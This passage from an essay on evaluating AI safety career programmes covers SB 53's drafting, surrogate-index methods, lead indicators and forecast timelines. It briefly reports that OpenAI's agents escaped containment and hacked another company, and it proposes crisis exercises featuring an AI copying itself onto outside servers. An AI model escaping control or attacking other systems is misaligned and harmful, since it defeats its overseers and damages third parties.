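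Secondary accounts can add their own errors. The San Francisco Public Press wrote that the working group had recommended protecting contractors. But Bommasani and colleagues left the choice open, writing that wider protection might improve accountability but would also cost more. An evaluator who relied on the news story would wrongly conclude that lawmakers had rejected the experts' advice on contractors.

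Another late addition resembles a request from OpenAI. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that on 11 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote to Newsom asking that developers be treated as compliant with state rules if they complied with federal or international frameworks. The September bill let a state agency designate federal rules as an alternative if they were at least as strict, an option missing from the committee's July summary. The timing is consistent with OpenAI having influenced the bill, but the final clause is narrower than its request, and others may have asked for something similar.

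The formal votes don't help identify who mattered, because no single legislator's vote was decisive. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 to 7, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8. An evaluator can, however, trace two decisions to Newsom, whose veto stopped SB 1047 and whose signature made SB 53 law, but can't see which of his advisers, if any, changed his mind.

The late edits may have had consequences. In summer 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped containment and hacked another company. Mission Local reports that, according to state officials, this did not trigger the state's law, apparently SB 53. The July 2025 version of the bill covered a loss of control that caused death, injury or property damage, but the final law covers only death or injury. OpenAI might have had to report the incident under the earlier wording, so whoever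 removed the reference to property could have had more effect than many people in more senior jobs.

### What it would take to credit one adviser

Markus Anderljung of GovAI was one of 24 experts who reviewed the working group's draft. GovAI runs a fellowship, and a programme that had trained a reviewer like him could truthfully report that a former fellow had advised on California's AI policy. To claim that the fellow had changed the law, it would need to know much more:

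1. what the fellow proposed, in writing and with a date;
2. whether the idea was already in SB 1047, New York's bill, an earlier draft or another reviewer's comments;
3. who accepted the proposal, and what they had planned to do before they saw it;
4. whether the wording survived the September edits;
5. whether developers or officials then did anything differently because of it.

Public records can answer the fourth question and part of the second. An evaluator could also compare the working group's March draft with its June report to see which passages changed after the review, though not whose comments changed them. The fellow could supply their comments to help answer the first question. The third is the hardest, because only the people who wrote the group's report or edited the bill know what they had intended. An evaluator would have to interview several of them separately, preferably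 while they still remember, and ask what changed their minds without first mentioning the fellow's name.

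## Which signs to record before the challenges arrive

Most of the decisions that matter are still to come, so for now the theory can only be tested with lead indicators. A programme that chooses its indicators after seeing how its alumni have done can nearly always find a flattering one. Suppose a fellowship trains 100 people for government and 40 of them end up at AI companies. Its staff could sincerely decide that influence inside the companies was the goal all along. If they had recorded government posts as the goal beforehand, they would have to report a partial failure.

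An indicator can also look favourable by chance. Suppose an evaluator checks 20 unrelated indicators of a programme that has no effect, and each has a 5% chance of looking favourable. The chance that at least one looks favourable is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). With five indicators it is 23%.

### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

Economists often face a similar delay, since a school reform may take decades to affect earnings. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a way to estimate long-term effects sooner. The evaluator first takes data on people whose early and late outcomes are both known, and learns how well the early ones predict the late one. The evaluator then applies those predictions to a new programme whose early outcomes are the only ones available. In the simplest version,

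predicted outcome = a + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + …

estimated long-term effect = average prediction for participants − average prediction for the comparison group

Here s₁ and s₂ are early outcomes, such as having a job after six months, and a, b₁ and b₂ come from the older data.

Suppose that 20% of people who were still in a field after 18 months held a senior post eight years later, compared with 2% of people who had left, a difference of 18 percentage points. If a new fellowship raises the share who stay from 40% to 50%, we would predict that it raises the share who later hold senior posts by 1.8 percentage points (10% × 18).

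This works only under three assumptions. First, participants and the comparison group must have been alike at the start, which random assignment achieves. Second, the programme's whole effect must pass through the early outcomes, a condition called surrogacy. Surrogacy fails if the fellowship also introduces people to a minister who later promotes them. It also fails if ambition both keeps people in the field and wins them senior posts, because a fellowship that paid people with less ambition to stay would then produce few senior officials. Third, the early outcomes must predict the late one in the new group as well as they did in the old data, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

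Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian scheme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the scheme and 1,040 to a control group, then followed them for nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside the late results from Riverside and tried to predict them using weights learned from 13,725 people in three other places. The scheme had actually raised the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

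| Time observed | Effect so far, taken at face value | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 6 years | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

After 18 months, the index was almost exactly right, while the effect taken at face value was nearly twice the true effect. Riverside encouraged people to take any job they could find, so participants started work sooner and their lead then shrank. A fellowship that mainly gets people into AI safety faster would probably also show a large early gap that narrows as rejected applicants catch up.

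*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which covers how companies handle this problem, calls the face-value reading an "autosurrogate". This means treating the short-run effect on a metric as the long-run effect, possibly after multiplying it by a conversion factor. A funder does much the same when it multiplies the number of placements by a fixed value per placement.

The index was accurate in Riverside, but no one could have been sure of that from the early data alone. When Athey and colleagues dropped the surrogacy assumption, the 18-month data were consistent with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Without the comparability assumption, the range was from a loss of 7.6 to a gain of 19.4. A direct test also showed that Riverside wasn't fully comparable with the other places, although the discrepancy was only about one point.

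### Why the method doesn't yet work for AI careers

No earlier group of trainees has lived through an intelligence explosion, so there are no data for calculating how much a safety job at 18 months raises the chance of a better decision when one comes. Evaluators have to guess how much weight to give such a job.

Comparisons would be doubtful even with older data, because rapid AI progress may change which posts matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse) gives the example of machine learning researchers, who currently have a lot of influence through their choice of employer and could refuse as a group to work for companies that cross certain lines. They will lose most of that influence once AI can do their research. A research job at a leading company could therefore change from a good sign to a poor one within months. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect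 challenges that nobody has thought of, so any list of important posts is probably incomplete.

Evaluators can still use part of the method. Several programmes have alumni from four or more years ago, so an evaluator could learn which early signs predicted that someone would still be in the field, or in a senior post, today. Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a shared library of such indices for job training and other subjects. An equivalent for AI careers would cover the early links in the theory but not the effect on decisions. Its weights would also come from years when far fewer people were competing for each job.

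### Early signs that people have tried

80,000 Hours has used the number of advising calls as a lead indicator, counting only calls with people whose applications passed a quality bar. When staff checked, this number seemed to track the plan changes that resulted from advising, weighted by their estimated impact. This is useful because the DIPY and similar measures take years to produce. But the check relied on staff's own impact estimates, which were partly forecasts.

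The number of advising calls is hard to interpret without knowing the quality bar for accepting people. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported that it had raised the bar for advising, which cut the number of calls by about 20%. Someone who looked only at that number would have seen a decline, even if the service had become better at choosing whom to help.

80,000 Hours' advertising shows how two early signs can support different decisions. Over two and a half years, the organisation spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and sponsored YouTube videos. The results generally met or exceeded its expectations. Its newsletter grew from about 279,000 subscribers at the end of 2022 to 563,000 two years later, which on its own would have been a reason to keep spending. In the second quarter of 2025, however, an internal analysis suggested that the adverts were not attracting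 especially promising users cheaply enough. 80,000 Hours cut its marketing budget from about $3 million in 2024 to about $1 million a year, without waiting to see how the new users' careers turned out.

The decision relied on judgements of who was promising. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, an essay by the researcher LawrenceC, contains some evidence on how reliable such judgements are. The anonymous senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior colleagues come from this essay. The senior researcher guessed how promising each colleague had seemed at a first meeting before 2021, then rated how promising they seemed now. The average change was 0.05 points out of ten, with a standard deviation of 1.37.

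Most ratings were between 5 and 8, so changes of that size are large compared with the differences between people. If the changes are normally distributed, nearly half of the 60 ratings moved by more than a point. People who had seemed most promising usually stayed level or fell slightly, while those with low ratings tended to rise, as one would expect if the first impressions were partly luck.

The exercise has two weaknesses, and the researcher pointed out one of them. The "first" ratings were guesses made years later, so hindsight may have brought them closer to the later ratings and made first impressions look more reliable than they were. The later ratings were the same person's opinions, often formed after a quick online search, and didn't measure what people had achieved. Mentors could produce much better evidence by writing down a rating at the first meeting, which takes a minute.

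Noisy ratings can still be useful for comparing groups. With 60 people, random changes of this size would shift the group's average by only about 0.18 points (1.37 ÷ √60). An evaluator could reasonably use early ratings to compare people who came through adverts with people who came through a podcast, while being much more cautious about using them to pick out individuals. But the errors average out only if they are independent. If a rater undervalues people from unfamiliar backgrounds, the average rating for a group of them will be too low.

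Averages also don't help if most of the impact comes from a few people whom early signs would have ruled out. Beth Barnes recalls in the same essay that an AI lab once discussed firing her because people weren't excited about her work. She later ran the project that became METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

### One indicator for each link

An evaluator could record at least one indicator for each of the five links in the theory, at set times counted from the admission decision. The thresholds below are starting points, and a funder should replace each one with the smallest effect that would make its grant worthwhile.

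| Link in the theory | What to record, and when | How someone could game it | Result that would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programme changes a career | Still in the field: share in paid work on the challenges after 6, 12 and 18 months | Pay alumni small stipends that cover the counting date | The data rule out a lead of 5 points over near-miss applicants at 18 months |
| The person reaches a relevant post | Authority: share who can approve, block or draft a named kind of decision after 12 and 18 months | Define the decision so loosely that any adviser qualifies | Fewer than 2 in 100 participants have this authority |
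| They are still there with usable knowledge | Tested knowledge: scores on unseen problems every 6 months | Teach people the test | Alumni in post score no higher than colleagues in similar jobs |
| They influence a decision | Advice in real incidents: whom decision-makers consulted in the first week of each one | Send unrequested advice and count it | Decision-makers consulted no alumni in the first ten incidents |
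| The decision is better | Crisis exercises: serious errors by teams with and without an alumnus, once a year | Rehearse the scenario | Teams with an alumnus clearly do no better |

The rule for the first row has to be strict about uncertainty, because a small study that finds no difference is weak evidence. If about half of each group works in the field and each group has 60 people, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is 18 percentage points either way. Even if participants and near-miss applicants did equally well, ruling out a five-point lead for participants would take about 770 people in each group. A simple comparison like this slightly favours the programme, so a failure would be more convincing.

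To measure authority, the evaluator should choose a list of decisions before looking at anyone's job. The list might include whether a company releases a model, which incidents developers must report, and which safety projects a government funds. A job title doesn't show whether a person can approve or block a decision, or writes the first draft of it, so the evaluator would ask the employer. Some employers will refuse to answer, especially in national security, and the evaluator should report how many did.

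Knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, so a good test would use problems written in the previous month, such as a new incident report with an important omission for the person to spot. Colleagues in similar jobs should take the same test at the same time, and the marker shouldn't know who attended the programme. If alumni scored higher than their colleagues after six months but not after 18, what the programme taught them wouldn't have lasted until it was needed.

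Crisis exercises have one large advantage over real posts, because the organiser can choose by lottery which teams get an alumnus. Every team would face the same simulated emergency, such as a stolen model or an AI system that has copied itself onto outside servers. Judges who don't run the programme would score the teams against a list of errors agreed beforehand. Otherwise, a team might score well just for sharing the programme's opinions. With 20 teams that have an alumnus and 20 that don't, the exercise would reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so organisers would have to pool results from several rounds. Participants also know that an exercise isn't real, and an adviser who does well in one may never be consulted during an actual emergency.

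Real incidents are the best check on that. An outside body should decide which incidents count, so that a programme can't choose only those that suit it. The list could include, for example, every report above a certain severity that a state regulator receives. When OpenAI disclosed in summer 2026 that its agents had escaped and hacked another company, an evaluator with such a list could have asked the officials involved, within days, whom they had consulted. If alumni had a 30% chance of being consulted in each incident, there would be only a 3% chance that nobody consulted them in any of the first ten (0.7¹⁰), so ten incidents without a consultation would be strong evidence that the true chance was lower. Alumni who are consulted may not change the decision, so the evaluator would still need to trace their influence.

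A system with a single indicator would be much easier to game. Athey and colleagues give the example of a website that judges adverts by how many people click on them. Clicks may have predicted sales well when the adverts were informative, but clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product. Also measuring the time people spend on the site makes the system harder to game. Similarly, a programme could keep alumni in the field with stipends, but the stipends wouldn't help them pass a test or get a call from a minister.

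The theory depends on all five links, so clear failure at any one would be enough to reject it for that programme. If enough of the large decisions come later than expected, recording every indicator for the same people would give future evaluators the data for a surrogate index.

### Writing the test down first

An evaluator can register these indicators in advance on a public site that dates and keeps every version, as they would the plan for a threshold study. The plan should state which people and outcomes it covers, how the evaluator will treat people they can't trace, and which results would lead the funder to expand, change or close the programme.

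Researchers often don't record how the results would affect funding decisions, but this record does the most to prevent people from explaining away a disappointing result. It also shows when a study isn't worth paying for because the funder would renew the grant whatever the result.

The evaluator can change the plan. If the important posts move from ministries to companies, the evaluator should add the new posts and record the reason and the date of the change before looking up any more outcomes. They should still report the results for the original list, so that readers can see whether the fellowship aimed at the wrong posts and whether it noticed quickly.

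Forecasts are a useful addition because they test the experts as well as the programme. Each mentor could state the probability that each fellow will still be in the field after 18 months. One common way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose 60% of fellows stay. Someone who says 60% for everyone scores 0.24. A mentor who says 80% for half of the fellows and 40% for the rest, and is right about those rates, scores 0.20. The difference measures how much the mentor knows about individuals beyond the average. If mentors' scores were no better than 0.24, funders would have less reason to trust their judgement on questions nobody can check, such as whose work matters most.

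Forecasters should also agree in advance on how to combine the results. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded dated predictions from their own scenario of AI progress. They concluded that, on quantitative measures, AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. That figure was an average over categories of prediction, while the average over individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. They reported all three and explained their choice, but a programme's staff might be tempted to report only the highest if a grant were at stake. Lifland and Kokotajlo also had to revise the 65% to about 75% in July, when more data had come in, so early scores may need revising.

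### What an 18-month follow-up can still inform

The same forecasters have since moved their dates much closer. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reports that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. The most bullish of them then gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

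Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected it to arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly because of AI. In August, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model.

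Forecasts that can move this far in three months may move again, but recent ones have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Forecasters with the best records in geopolitics underestimated it the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume they will have time for a long study.

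| Admission decision | 18-month result due |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | December 2026 |
| January 2026 | July 2027 |
| June 2026 | December 2027 |
| January 2027 | July 2028 |

Under the November forecasts, a result in July 2028 has at most a 35–65% chance of arriving before AI that outperforms top experts. A study of people admitted by June 2025 could start now and inform grants for 2027. It can still be registered in advance, as long as nobody has yet compared the outcomes of admitted and rejected applicants. Programmes already have some idea of how their alumni are doing, so someone outside the programmes should choose the definitions.

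For new cohorts, results after three and six months are more likely to arrive in time. They would show whether a programme gets people into posts faster than they would manage alone, which may be most of what it can achieve in a short period. Riverside shows that these early gains can't be assumed to last. But a temporary lead may be all that matters if the important decisions come within a year.

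The 18-month result would be most useful if AI progress slowed, whether by agreement or because the forecasts were wrong. Funders would then have time to act on it, and the people they had placed would have longer to influence events. The result could also help funders choose between recruiting more people and supporting those already in relevant jobs. If most alumni reach such jobs but many leave within a year, paying to keep experienced people may do more than recruiting another cohort.

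Some follow-up should depend on events instead of the calendar. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes agreeing in advance on a trigger point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half of the work of machine learning researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse intended this to stop decision-makers from overlooking a series of small changes, but evaluators could use it too. Within two weeks of the trigger, they would record which alumni and near-miss applicants held which posts, and whom decision-makers were consulting. They would need to settle beforehand who decides whether the trigger point has been reached, because the companies with the best data on automation may have reasons to announce it late.
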